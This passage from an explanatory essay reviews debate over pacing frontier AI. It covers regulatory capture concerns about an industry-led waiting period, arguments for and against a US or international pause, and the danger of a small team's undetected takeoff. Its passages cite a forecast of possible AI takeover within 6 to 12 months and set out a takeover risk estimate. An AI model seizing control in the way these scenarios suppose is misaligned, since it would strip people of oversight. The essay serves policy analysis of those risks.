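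*Regulatory capture* happens when an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests instead of the public's. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a response to the September essay, Dave Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when the proposal comes from the head of the company that is winning the race. The November plan also met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

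Some of the plan's details count against this suspicion. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that only wanted protection would probably ask for the opposite. The plan also exempts smaller companies, which makes it harder to use the law against new competitors.

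Making everyone wait the same length of time would tend to preserve the leader's advantage. Regulators who depend on companies for expertise may also come to share the companies' views. Independent evaluators would be more credible if the companies neither chose nor paid them.

The exemption for small companies also leaves out Byrnes's scenario. To cover it, the law would have to apply to anyone with about ten data-centre chips. It would then burden thousands of universities and start-ups that pose no danger, and a team that wanted to stay hidden could still choose not to register.

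### The case for a pause

Amodei opposes a general pause. He thinks it is infeasible, would risk letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and would delay great benefits. He also believes developers can make the risks very small if they make the right choices.

Lifland disagrees, because he thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, much longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume research, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

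A slowdown in the United States might also slow China. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. This makes a short pause safer, but China's own research would continue, so an agreement would still be needed.

Christiano has also called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, although he has long argued that takeoff will be gradual.

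The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he took Amodei to be suggesting that the driver slow to 50, when in Häggström's view the only safe choice was to stop. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, says that after reading about the 14-day wait he should have written 85 instead of 50.

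One argument against stopping is that it might be hard to start again. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that recent progress depends on a surge of investment, which would collapse during a pause and be difficult to revive. It also argues that never building superintelligence would be worse than accepting a moderate risk of extinction. But companies could keep selling existing models during a pause, so investment might not disappear. Even if it did, progress would probably slow rather than stop forever, since chips would continue to improve.

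A pause that covered only large training runs would not stop a small team. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would restrict dangerous AI research as well as the scale of training. The research restrictions would in principle cover a small team, but inspectors can find a large data centre far more easily than a few people testing an algorithm on toy problems.

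### Preparing for the less likely route

An unlikely route can still account for a substantial share of the danger. Suppose, for illustration, that takeoff through automated research has a 60 per cent chance of happening and that one in ten such takeoffs ends in disaster. Takeoff from a small team's program has only a 2 per cent chance, but half of those takeoffs end in disaster because nobody has time to respond. The probability of disaster is then 6 per cent from the first route and 1 per cent from the second, so the small team's program accounts for 1 in 31 takeoffs but 1 in 7 disasters.

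When there is less warning, people also have to prepare earlier. Forecasts usually give a coastal town days to prepare for a hurricane, so residents can board up their windows after the forecast. A tsunami from a nearby earthquake may arrive within minutes, so the sirens and escape routes have to be there already. Similarly, a government could lengthen a waiting period after evaluators reported that research was accelerating, but the week someone switched on a brain-like AI would be too late to start studying that kind of AI.

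The size of the potential harm doesn't justify every precaution, because some would be very burdensome and achieve little. Monitoring everyone who owns ten chips would be intrusive and might still miss the team that made the discovery. Research on how to align and test a brain-like AI would be far less burdensome, and that team could use the results even if no regulator knew it existed. Making computer networks harder to hack would help in either scenario.
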